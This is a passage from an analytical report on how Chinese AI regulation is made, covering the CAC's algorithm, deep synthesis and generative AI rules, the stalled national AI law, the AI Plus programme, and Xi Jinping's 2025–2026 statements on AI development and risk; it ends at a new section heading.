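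The final rule also protects workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery apps pushed riders to run red lights to meet their deadlines. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The CAC's draft of August 2021 included a clause on workers' pay and rest, and advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason. An engineering manager at one delivery platform later told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, but Sheehan did not measure whether riders were better off. Journalists and scholars could influence the rule in a way that organised workers could not, and Sheehan notes that police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes in the same years.

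The ban on using algorithms for unfair competition probably also came from bargaining between agencies. It was new in the final version, which the market regulator signed. The regulator, which enforces competition law, had not signed the August draft.

### Face swaps and a change of name

In February 2019 an internet user put the face of the actress Yang Mi into a 1994 television drama, and the clip spread widely. Two months later a legislative subcommittee announced an amendment to the civil code against faking a person's likeness. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November the CAC and two other agencies responded with a rule requiring labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. They issued the rule quickly, but it was vague, and the CAC later wrote a fuller one.

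Officials were then talking about "deepfakes". In a May 2020 report, the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, called the term unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The new term had never appeared in Chinese state media, but in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for it directly or officials simply picked it up.

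Tencent wanted a milder rule, but the new name may also have made the rule broader. The report had described many useful kinds of AI-generated content, and the CAC's definition covered them too, including text and image enhancement. The regulators might have written a broad definition anyway.

The table gives the dates and signatories of the three rules.

| Rule | Draft | Final text | In force | Signatories |
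|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, market regulator |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | CAC, NDRC, Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator |

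The CAC drafted the first two rules in a similar way. One of its bureaus prepared a text and sent it to the other bureaus, then to other agencies. The CAC then published a draft under its own name, collected comments, revised the text and consulted the agencies again. More than a hundred experts may advise on a single rule, and some write parts of it. Outsiders can often work out which bureau is in charge from the address given for public comments. The CAC's legal bureau seems to have drafted the first two rules, and its cybersecurity coordination bureau the third. Outsiders have no similar clue to which senior official approved the final text.

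### From the April draft to the July measures

The agencies signed the deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It technically covered most generative AI, but CAC officials considered it inadequate. The labels it required make sense for fake videos but are less useful for a chatbot's written answers, and the rule applied only to services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft of a new rule. Seven agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July, and it differs from the draft in several places.

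| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China, with no stated exemption | Public services only; organisations that do not offer their systems to the public are exempt |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
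| Training data | Providers must ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unacceptable answers | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Security assessment and registration | All services offered to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
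| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension and fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, with no fines |

The most important change was that companies had to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. A company that trains a model on text from millions of websites cannot promise that all the text is true or that the model will never make something up, but it can show that it filtered the data and tested the answers. The exemption also let universities and companies build systems for research or internal use without applying to the CAC.

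The narrower registration requirement was a smaller concession than it looks, because almost any popular chatbot can influence public opinion. The critics won changes on technical feasibility and cost, but the Party kept its control over content, which still had to reflect "core socialist values", and providers were still responsible for what their systems generated.

### Who wanted a softer text

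The best-documented critics are scholars, who held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, one of the most prominent, based the title of one of her analyses on a phrase common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (anquan). The title presented a lighter rule as a way of protecting security.

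Companies argued less publicly. Singer and Sheehan report that several large firms, particularly Baidu, lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users only a month before the CAC's draft appeared, so it had an obvious interest in the rules. The NDRC probably wanted a softer text too, but the only direct evidence is its signature on the final measures.

The leadership was already moving in the direction these groups wanted. The economy had grown by about 3 percent in 2022, official youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and American controls on advanced chips appeared to threaten China's whole AI industry. On 28 April 2023, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for attention to developing general AI as well as to preventing risks, according to the readout of its meeting.

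The CAC had followed its usual strict approach until other participants persuaded it that this approach no longer suited the leaders' priorities. They were bargaining over the details of a direction the leaders had set, so the softening does not show that agencies can overrule the leaders.

### Registration and testing before release

The 2021 rule created an algorithm registry, which the later rules reused. Companies must submit an anquan assessment and information on how they trained and use each algorithm, including the datasets. The CAC publishes a short version of each filing. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app because each covers a different algorithm. Sheehan recounts that in early meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors.

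The CAC added pre-release testing for generative AI. TC260's security requirements of February 2024 list 31 risks, most of them to do with content, discrimination, commercial violations or individual rights. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer. Some questions in the second set are about Chinese politics and history, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that declines anything sensitive.

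CAC teams check the results, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. The number of generative AI services that completed the filing rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that the authorities have become more confident that they can control what models write. They also suggest that officials may worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a bad answer reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

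Enforcement has been patchy. In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced action against three companies that had put generative AI services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, this was the first publicly disclosed case of a regulator formally penalising domestic AI firms under the 2022 and 2023 rules. One of the sites in the Shanghai campaign had cloned a user's voice without consent, and another gave instructions for exposing people's private information.

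The CAC has kept adding narrower rules. Since September 2025 providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file data, though many short videos still carry no label. The regulator then turned to companion chatbots. Its draft rules of December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

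The rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A South China Morning Post headline that month, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, shows that the largest companies took them seriously. This is a new subject for a regulator that began with news feeds, since a companion chatbot could harm a lonely or suicidal user even if its answers were politically acceptable.

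### A law on the list, then off it

The State Council listed an AI law in its annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 as a bill being prepared for the legislature's standing committee. Sheehan wrote in July 2023 that China would probably release a comprehensive AI law "in the years ahead".

Scholars published their own drafts without waiting for an official one. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023. It proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk activities that would need a permit. In March 2024 a group that included Zhang Linghan published another proposal.

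The State Council no longer listed the bill in its 2025 plan, promising instead to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". In its plan, the legislature told the relevant departments to study and draft such items. The 2017 national plan had set 2025 as the date for the first AI laws. Members of the legislature kept asking for an AI law. A proposal by Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies would have divided AI uses into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups, much as the European Union's AI Act does. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao found no meaningful news of the law in the legislative committees' reports for that year.

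The legislature did add AI to a national statute, through an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment commits the state to support AI research, data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, but it creates no specific duty for AI developers. This is milder than Singh's description of the proposal in Business Standard as a tightening of the rules on AI safety and ethics.

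Officials have talked about a general AI law more often in 2026, though their wording varies by institution. In March Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature, promised more research on AI legislation (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, 2026). Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, promised to accelerate that research (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). In May a vice-minister of justice listed "comprehensive legislation" on AI among the year's priorities (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026).

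In the preface to its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but the plan includes no AI law among the 14 drafts scheduled for submission or the 28 others under preparation. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) has a full translation.

The NDRC has used the strongest language about passing an AI law. Its spokesman said on 31 July that it would speed up work on the legislation, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He also mentioned transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu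 chuẩn*.

Three days after Wang spoke, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but no AI law. It did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

### Why the law has not come

Singer and Sheehan see the delay as part of the turn towards growth after ChatGPT. A broad law might have frightened investors and burdened companies that were trying to catch up with American ones. The softer chatbot rule of 2023 supports this explanation, but the dates fit less well. The bill stayed on the State Council's list through 2024 and disappeared in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that restored the leaders' confidence. In Singer and Sheehan's account, confidence usually leads to tighter control. They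 add that the economy was still weak, which may explain why it did not this time. The listing may also never have meant much, with no agency working seriously on a text.

Zhang Linghan denied in Legal Daily in May 2025 that the law had lost importance. She argued that the new wording allowed for a system of laws, some on AI in general and others on data or particular industries. She also pointed out that bills often drop out of annual plans and later pass. Revisions to the Company Law were not in every plan, and rules on protecting children online were added and removed several times. Her examples are good evidence that removal need not be final, but Zhang had campaigned for the law and had reason to describe its removal as favorably as possible. The 2026 promise of "comprehensive legislation" gives her reading some support, although there is still no public bill a year and a half after her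 article.

Other scholars argue that waiting is sensible. 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, reports a tentative academic consensus that China should not expect to pass one comprehensive law in a single step. The legal scholar Deng Dewen (鄧德文), interviewed in HK01's *當AI越來越強大*, thinks lawmakers have deliberately left themselves time to observe, and cites the word "interim" in the title of the 2023 measures. He also says the legislature is preparing a draft law, though no official document confirms this. Local governments are passing their own AI legislation, which 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents as exploratory work for later safety rules. Regulators did take this approach with algorithms, issuing a rough rule and then a better one. But an observer could describe almost any delay as deliberate, so the argument needs evidence of what lawmakers are waiting to learn.

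International competition may also matter. Geopolitechs says it would be surprising if China adopted anything like the European Union's law, given China's rivalry with the United States, and that the result will probably be something between a full AI law and today's patchwork of rules. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that an official in the legislature's research office has also signalled a tailored approach.

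Disagreement among the agencies is a plausible reason for the delay, but there is little direct evidence for it. A general law would have to specify who is in charge. The national AI office proposed by the Academy of Social Sciences, for example, would have taken work from the CAC, MIIT or both. The State Council's 2026 plan names the drafting agency for every bill it schedules for submission, but it names none for AI. The NDRC, not the CAC, spoke about the law in July and November. The two agencies may be competing for it, or the NDRC may have spoken only because it was holding a press conference.

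The pressure to settle the matter is also lower than in 2023, because other institutions have filled some of the gaps. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, its first document devoted to them, according to Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026). Under these articles, courts generally hold an AI company liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. A chatbot provider can be liable if it fails to act after a victim reports a defamatory answer. In November the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI. Under the draft, companies that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could cite this as grounds for reduced liability, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

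These substitutes have limits. The lawyer Zeng Lin, whom 钟 quotes, points out that the 2023 measures are only a departmental rule. Courts can use them to judge how careful a company should have been, but not to decide who owns a copyright or whether training a model infringed it. Companies also complain that the patchwork of rules duplicates requirements, involves too many procedures before release and places heavy burdens on small firms. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that scholars at Zhejiang University tried to address these complaints in another draft AI law in October 2026. A general law could thus mean less regulation for some companies, which weakens the idea that Beijing is avoiding one simply to help industry.

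Economic caution and a preference for flexibility are the best-supported explanations for the delay. They reinforce each other, since the agencies could respond to new problems without a statute. A dispute over who would lead may well have added to it, but that is a guess.

### What agencies can decide without the leaders

Agencies and their advisers settled much of the content of the three rules. They chose the legal term for synthetic media, added protection for delivery riders, and replaced an impossible standard of accuracy with one that companies could meet. TC260 set the pass marks. There is no sign that Xi or the Standing Committee took part in these choices. The CAC already had authority over online content, and the leaders already regarded the subject as a problem, so the CAC needed other agencies' agreement on details more than new instructions.

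A general AI law requires decisions that no agency can make alone. Someone has to choose the lead regulator, take powers from other agencies if necessary, and put the bill on the legislature's agenda, which the Party controls. Scholars have written at least three complete drafts, but they cannot make those decisions or settle how much economic risk the leaders will accept for the sake of control. They were able to win a softer chatbot rule in 2023 because the leaders were already moving that way.

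An outsider could have predicted the first two rules by the end of 2020. The CAC had a committee at work, had tried out early versions of the requirements, and had the support of a Central Committee document. The AI law had appeared in two annual plans and scholars had paid it a good deal of attention, but no agency had publicly produced a draft. Another official promise to accelerate the law would be weak evidence that the leaders had decided to go ahead. It would be much stronger evidence if the State Council's 2027 plan named an agency to draft it.

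## The Politburo session of April 2025 and the AI Plus programme

While the general AI law stalled, AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, moved quickly. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in March 2024 in his annual work report to the legislature, and by August 2025 the State Council had given it numerical targets and put the NDRC in charge. The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018.

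AI Plus is named after "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign that brought shops, taxis and restaurants online. AI was only the 11th item in that campaign's policy paper, according to Geopolitechs. Under AI Plus, officials are supposed to get factories, hospitals, schools, farms and their own offices to use AI.

### How the Politburo prepares a study session

The official report of a study session does not describe how it was prepared. Most of what outsiders know comes from former lecturers and Chinese magazines. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) collects their accounts. Politburo members can suggest topics from their own portfolios, and the Party's General Office, its leading groups and major policy institutions can suggest topics that fit current events. Gore presumes that the General Secretary makes the final choice. The Central Policy Research Office,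 the leadership's in-house think tank, then looks for a lecturer with the help of the relevant ministries and oversees the content.

Qin Yaqing, a foreign policy scholar who lectured in 2004, spent four months preparing a 45-minute talk and rehearsed it in several mock seminars. A typical session lasts about two hours, with roughly 80 minutes for the lecture, 30 for questions and discussion, and 10 for the General Secretary's closing remarks.

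The leaders may have chosen the topic of the April session before DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, although several analysts linked the session to that model. If the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, needed as long to prepare as Qin did, he started around the end of December. The leaders may then have found the topic more urgent after the release. This is only a guess based on Qin's experience, because nobody has published the date of the choice.

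Gore thinks the sessions have become less educational under Xi. Scholars gave all the lectures in the first term of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. In his own first term, Xi invited 35 officials, executives and other non-scholars, and some sessions had no lecturer. The Center for Strategic Translation likewise describes the topics as signals to officials across the country. Judged by those topics, technology has become more important. The current Politburo had devoted about a quarter of its sessions to it by January 2026, compared with around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

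The leaders may still learn something. Lecturers often finish with "work recommendations", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities*, and some of these may influence policy. Zhang Li of the education ministry, who lectured in 2006, believed that the discussion after his talk led to larger subsidies for poor rural students. But he was judging the effect of his own lecture, and China had a different leader then.

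Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, helped found an AI institute in 1986, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. He also started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. His research is on computer vision and pattern recognition, not the language models behind chatbots.

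Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took the choice of Zheng as a sign that the newest developments did not especially interest the Politburo. Her comment appears in *Forum: Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments by Webster, Loke and others. The choice seems weak evidence for that. The organisers may have wanted a senior scientist they trusted. The lecture is also not public, and Zheng may well have talked about newer systems in it.

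### What Xinhua reported

The public record of the session is an eight-paragraph report by the state news agency, Xinhua. The fullest English version is CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

Much of the report is about self-reliance. Xi called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, so that China would have a complete set of AI hardware and software under its own control. He wanted the state to direct resources towards a national goal, an approach Chinese officials call the "new whole-nation system".

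Xi said China's advantages in applying AI were plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a large market. He said companies should lead the work, together with universities, research institutes and users, and the government should help through tax policy, procurement, intellectual property rules and education.

One paragraph deals with risk. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He told officials to speed up work on laws and ethical standards and build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. In the last paragraph, he called AI a potential "international public good" and promised help to developing countries.

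CSET's English translation leaves out the frankest statement in Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi's admission that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies. In the next sentence, he tells officials to face disparities head-on, but without the admission, an English reader does not learn which disparities he meant. The omission is a small slip in a careful translation.

Xinhua gave only two sentences to the lecture and the discussion. Zheng spoke and made suggestions, and the members listened and "engaged in discussion". Outsiders do not know what he suggested, what anyone asked or whether anyone disagreed. They also have only selected parts of Xi's speech. The Party sometimes publishes a full text later, but this can take years. A speech on Marxist economics that Xi gave at a study session in November 2015 appeared in August 2020.

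### Seven readings of the same text

Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists for their views on the report and published seven comments. The specialists differed considerably on what was important.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, stressed applications, arguing that China believes it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental tasks. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society focused on chips and read Xi's words as a response to American export controls and to the danger of falling behind, which he thought the leadership probably saw as an existential threat. The two readings are compatible, since a country can want both its own chips and more users, but they suggest different priorities for government spending.

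Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute noticed Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. She thought policymakers were tacitly willing to see AGI developed if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Her interpretation relies heavily on a phrase that Xi applied to the methods of science.

Observers disagreed most sharply about risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" was Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far, and he expected regulatory action soon. Some observers credit Chinese safety experts with influencing the speech. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new and that a paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they pointed out that Xi named no technology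 or scenario, and that Chinese documents from 2021 and February 2025 already mentioned similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms. They concluded that he was amplifying an existing policy. Toner saw mostly continuity and noted that the report did not mention language models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) or AGI.

Wagner and Zhou's reading has proved the most accurate, since the regulatory steps that followed, such as the amended Cybersecurity Law, were modest. Toner was right about which subjects were missing, but their omission did not mean that the government had overlooked them. Four months later, the State Council's document on AI Plus discussed agents at length, as well as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

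It is unclear which dangers Xi had in mind. Two months earlier, at a study session on public order, he had listed AI security next to food safety, workplace safety and disaster prevention, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). His request for emergency response systems suggests something more serious than a chatbot giving a politically awkward answer. He could have meant a cyber attack, a large-scale fraud, a power grid failure or a system that nobody can stop.

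These cases suggest some rules for reading a readout. New wording is more informative than strong wording, because officials repeat strong phrases for years. The first step is therefore to compare the text with the last one on the same subject. A missing topic proves little, especially in a text of eight paragraphs. Translations need checking against the Chinese. The best test of a new phrase is whether it later appears in documents that give an agency a task.

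### Did the Politburo begin AI Plus?

AI Plus was already 13 months old at the time of the study session, so the session cannot have begun the policy. Li had reaffirmed the programme in his work report of March 2025, according to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*. Xi did not use the slogan "AI Plus" in the published account of the session, but it appeared that day in the readout of a separate Politburo meeting on the economy. That meeting called for faster implementation of the programme, according to China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2025).

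The Politburo discusses the work report before the Premier delivers it, and according to the Takshashila Institution it did so on 28 February 2025. If it followed the same procedure in 2024, its members had already accepted the AI Plus slogan when the public first heard it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the Premier started AI Plus and the Politburo joined in a year later. Outsiders don't know who proposed the slogan or whether Xi paid it any attention at that stage.

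The session affected the State Council's *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence Plus" Action*, dated 21 August 2025, which repeat several of Xi's points from April. They name three of the four advantages he said China has, describe AI as an international public good, and call for the same systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The 2017 plan took about a year from the scientists' proposal to publication, so the drafters probably started work on the opinions before April and added Xi's language after the session.

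The NDRC was probably the lead drafter. The opinions do not name their author, but they put the NDRC in charge of overall coordination, and an NDRC official answered press questions about them, as MOST officials had for the 2017 plan. The State Council formally approved the opinions. It is not public whether the Politburo Standing Committee also reviewed them, as it had the 2017 plan.

### From the opinions to the Five-Year Plan

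The opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They also list eight kinds of support, including data, computing power, open-source software, talent and security. The NDRC official said the government had acted because some people understood AI's usefulness better than others, suppliers did not offer what customers needed, and many projects failed at the last step before practical use.

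The next step was the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the country's economic and social goals for 2026 to 2030. The legislature adopted the plan in March 2026, but the Party had written proposals for it in 2025. According to Xi's explanation of the proposals to the Central Committee, the Politburo set up a drafting group in January 2025 with Xi as its head and Li Qiang, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies. The group worked under the Politburo Standing Committee. It therefore included the leaders connected with the CAC, the NDRC and the CSTC. This is better evidence of high-level involvement than exists for most AI decisions, although the plan covers the whole economy and nobody has said who wrote the parts on AI.

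Li continued to promote AI through the cabinet. In February 2026 he chaired a State Council study session on AI and called for progress in research, industry and applications together, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). In April the Politburo promised to "fully implement" AI Plus and improve AI governance, according to China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026).

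Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC has said that the government intends to organise key projects during the plan period, with priority for settings such as mines, work at heights and disaster response. It also intends to keep building "pilot bases" for manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, where companies can test AI with shared computing power, data and models. More than 30 such bases exist, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Wang also promised stronger regulation.

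### What the adoption targets measure

The targets in the opinions have attracted attention because they are so high. In December 2026 Xinhua published another high figure, which it attributed to the NDRC.

| Figure | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 percent | Target for 2027 | Adoption of new-generation smart devices, agents and other applications |
| Over 90 percent | Target for 2030 | Adoption of the same devices and applications |
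| Over 80 percent | NDRC claim, late 2026 | "Overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries |

The first two rows follow the translation in the newsletter Geopolitechs. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) lists only devices and agents, without the "other applications" that make the category open-ended. Neither version specifies what the 70 percent is a share of, which could be people, households, companies or devices in use. Geopolitechs interprets the target as more than 70 percent of people in China.

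Elsewhere, the opinions list phones and computers with built-in AI, connected cars, robots, smart home equipment and wearables among the new-generation devices. If the government counts phones towards the target, people could meet much of it by replacing their old ones, even if few companies change how they work.

The NDRC's claim does not show that China has passed its 2027 target early, because the 80 percent figure measures something different from the target. Xinhua did not explain how the commission calculated the figure or which industries are "key". An industry might count because most of its firms use AI in their main operations, or because a few factories use cameras to spot faulty products, which Chinese factories could do long before chatbots existed.

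Other official evidence suggests that deep adoption is still limited. Wang told journalists in November that China had more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which widely use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. But Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, said that strict reliability requirements, varied production conditions and cost make it hard to deploy AI at scale in manufacturing. Yang added that AI's short-term contribution to growth would depend on investment in computing infrastructure. Both remarks are in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). A very high penetration rate fits Yang's comments only if it counts fairly shallow uses.

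### The provinces respond

Within about a week of the April 2025 session, Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised a new computing power system and faster progress on AI Plus. Such public declarations of loyalty are called *biaotai* (表态) in Chinese politics. They show how quickly a signal from the leadership reaches local officials, but not whether those officials will act on it.

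Many local governments had already acted on AI, often in the same way. Earlier in 2025 the Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, said that the region "cannot be absent" from the field. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes how competition between local governments led to duplicated projects and wasted money, as it had in solar panels and electric vehicles. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that this competition could leave overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, criticised local governments for blindly supporting new industries with tax breaks and direct investment.

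Xi made the same complaint at a conference on cities in July 2025. He said that officials named AI, computing power and electric vehicles whenever they proposed projects, and he asked whether every province should develop in those directions. The State Council published its AI Plus opinions the next month, so from the start the NDRC had to promote AI while telling local officials not to overdo it. An NDRC official said the commission would adapt the programme to local conditions and avoid "herd-like behavior".

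In this case the provinces followed the signal too eagerly, whereas the theory of fragmented authoritarianism would lead an observer to expect them to stall. When Beijing is praising AI, a local leader gains from having a visible AI project, such as a data centre, and may have moved to another post by the time it stands empty. Centralised command does not prevent this and may make it worse, because every province receives the same signal at once.

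Local plans have since become somewhat more specific. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, for instance, focuses on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and on AI agents for particular industries. Other provinces could easily choose the same two fields, so one plan is weak evidence that the duplication has stopped.

### What Xi said in 2026

Xi spoke about AI several times in 2026, to different audiences. On 20 January he told ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making" technological change, and compared it to the Industrial Revolution and the arrival of the internet. He wanted faster progress on Chinese technology but warned the provinces not to rush in "blindly or recklessly" or abandon older industries for new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic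 tech* (2026). The Party journal Qiushi didn't publish the speech until 30 April, so outsiders had to rely on press accounts for more than three months.

Ten days after the Party School speech, the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, heads an MIIT telecommunications think tank. Xi again asked for development that suits local conditions and differs from place to place, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

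In July, two months after his summit with Trump, Xi spoke in person for the first time at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI gathering. He referred to "loss of control" (失控). In *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies knows of no earlier occasion on which Xi applied that term specifically to AI. Chinese leaders had long asked for AI to be "controllable", but that can also mean political control, cybersecurity or independence from foreign suppliers.

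Arcesati adds that Xi had already raised the danger in January, when he discussed future technologies in general at a Politburo study session. In the published readout, Xi only told officials to "guard against related risks". Either a fuller version of the speech contained the phrase or Arcesati had another occasion in mind. If the former, the readout omitted the words that a foreign safety researcher would have looked for.

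Xi also spoke in July of "inherent and secondary" risks. "Inherent" may refer to faults within a model, and "secondary" to harm that follows from its use. Arcesati thinks the phrase could mean he is more worried about AI behaving unpredictably. But she finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the central concern of international safety researchers, that a highly capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before Xi's remarks suggested a broader idea of human control, which included protecting people's judgment.

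The audience is one reason for caution, because Xi was presenting China as a leader in global AI governance as a new World AI Cooperation Organization was starting work in Shanghai. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that, as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has a growing incentive to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. But she also reports that Xi had given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier, which suggests the message was not meant only for foreigners.

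In October the Party and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. The guidelines renewed the promise to implement AI Plus fully and listed connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots among the products to promote. They also warned against investment bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, and said the authorities would hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, Reuters reported.

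| Date | Occasion | On development | On risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Chinese chips and software; wide application | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| January 2026 | Speech to ministers and provincial leaders | AI is "epoch-making"; faster progress on Chinese technology | Reckless investment by provinces |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference | Cooperation between people and machines; open-source AI | Loss of control; "inherent and secondary" risks; monitoring and emergency response |
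| October 2026 | Joint Party and State Council guidelines | AI Plus in full; breakthroughs in core technology | Investment bubbles; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The leadership's economic aims have hardly changed. It still wants AI used throughout the economy, on technology that China controls, and still repeats the 2017 plan's phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". The request for monitoring, warning and emergency systems has been nearly constant since April 2025. Its repetition a year and a half later suggests that the systems did not yet exist or did not satisfy the leaders, although Chinese documents also repeat instructions that officials already follow.

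The warnings about investment have become firmer, from a question to a conference in July 2025 to a warning to provincial leaders in January 2026 and a threat of punishment in October. The threat came in a joint Party and State Council document, which carries more political weight than the State Council's own opinions on AI Plus. Waste is also easier to punish than a failure to prepare for AI risks, because an empty data centre has a cost and usually an official who approved it.

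On safety, the main change is in what Xi has been willing to say in public. In April 2025, an outsider could reasonably have predicted a large programme for applying AI, led by the NDRC, with a passage on risk monitoring. Nothing published then would have justified predicting that Xi would speak of AI and loss of control 15 months later. His speech is evidence that the idea has reached the top of the Party, but neither the speech nor the October guidelines, as Reuters reported them, put a particular agency in charge of preventing loss of control.

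## Unpublished orders on Nvidia chips and the sale of Manus

The State Council published its AI Plus targets, but officials also give AI companies important instructions that they never publish. Since mid-2025, they have limited purchases from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, largely through such instructions. In April 2026, the NDRC publicly ordered the cancellation of the AI company Manus's sale to Meta, but the order was one sentence long and gave no reason.

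### Instructions that leave no record

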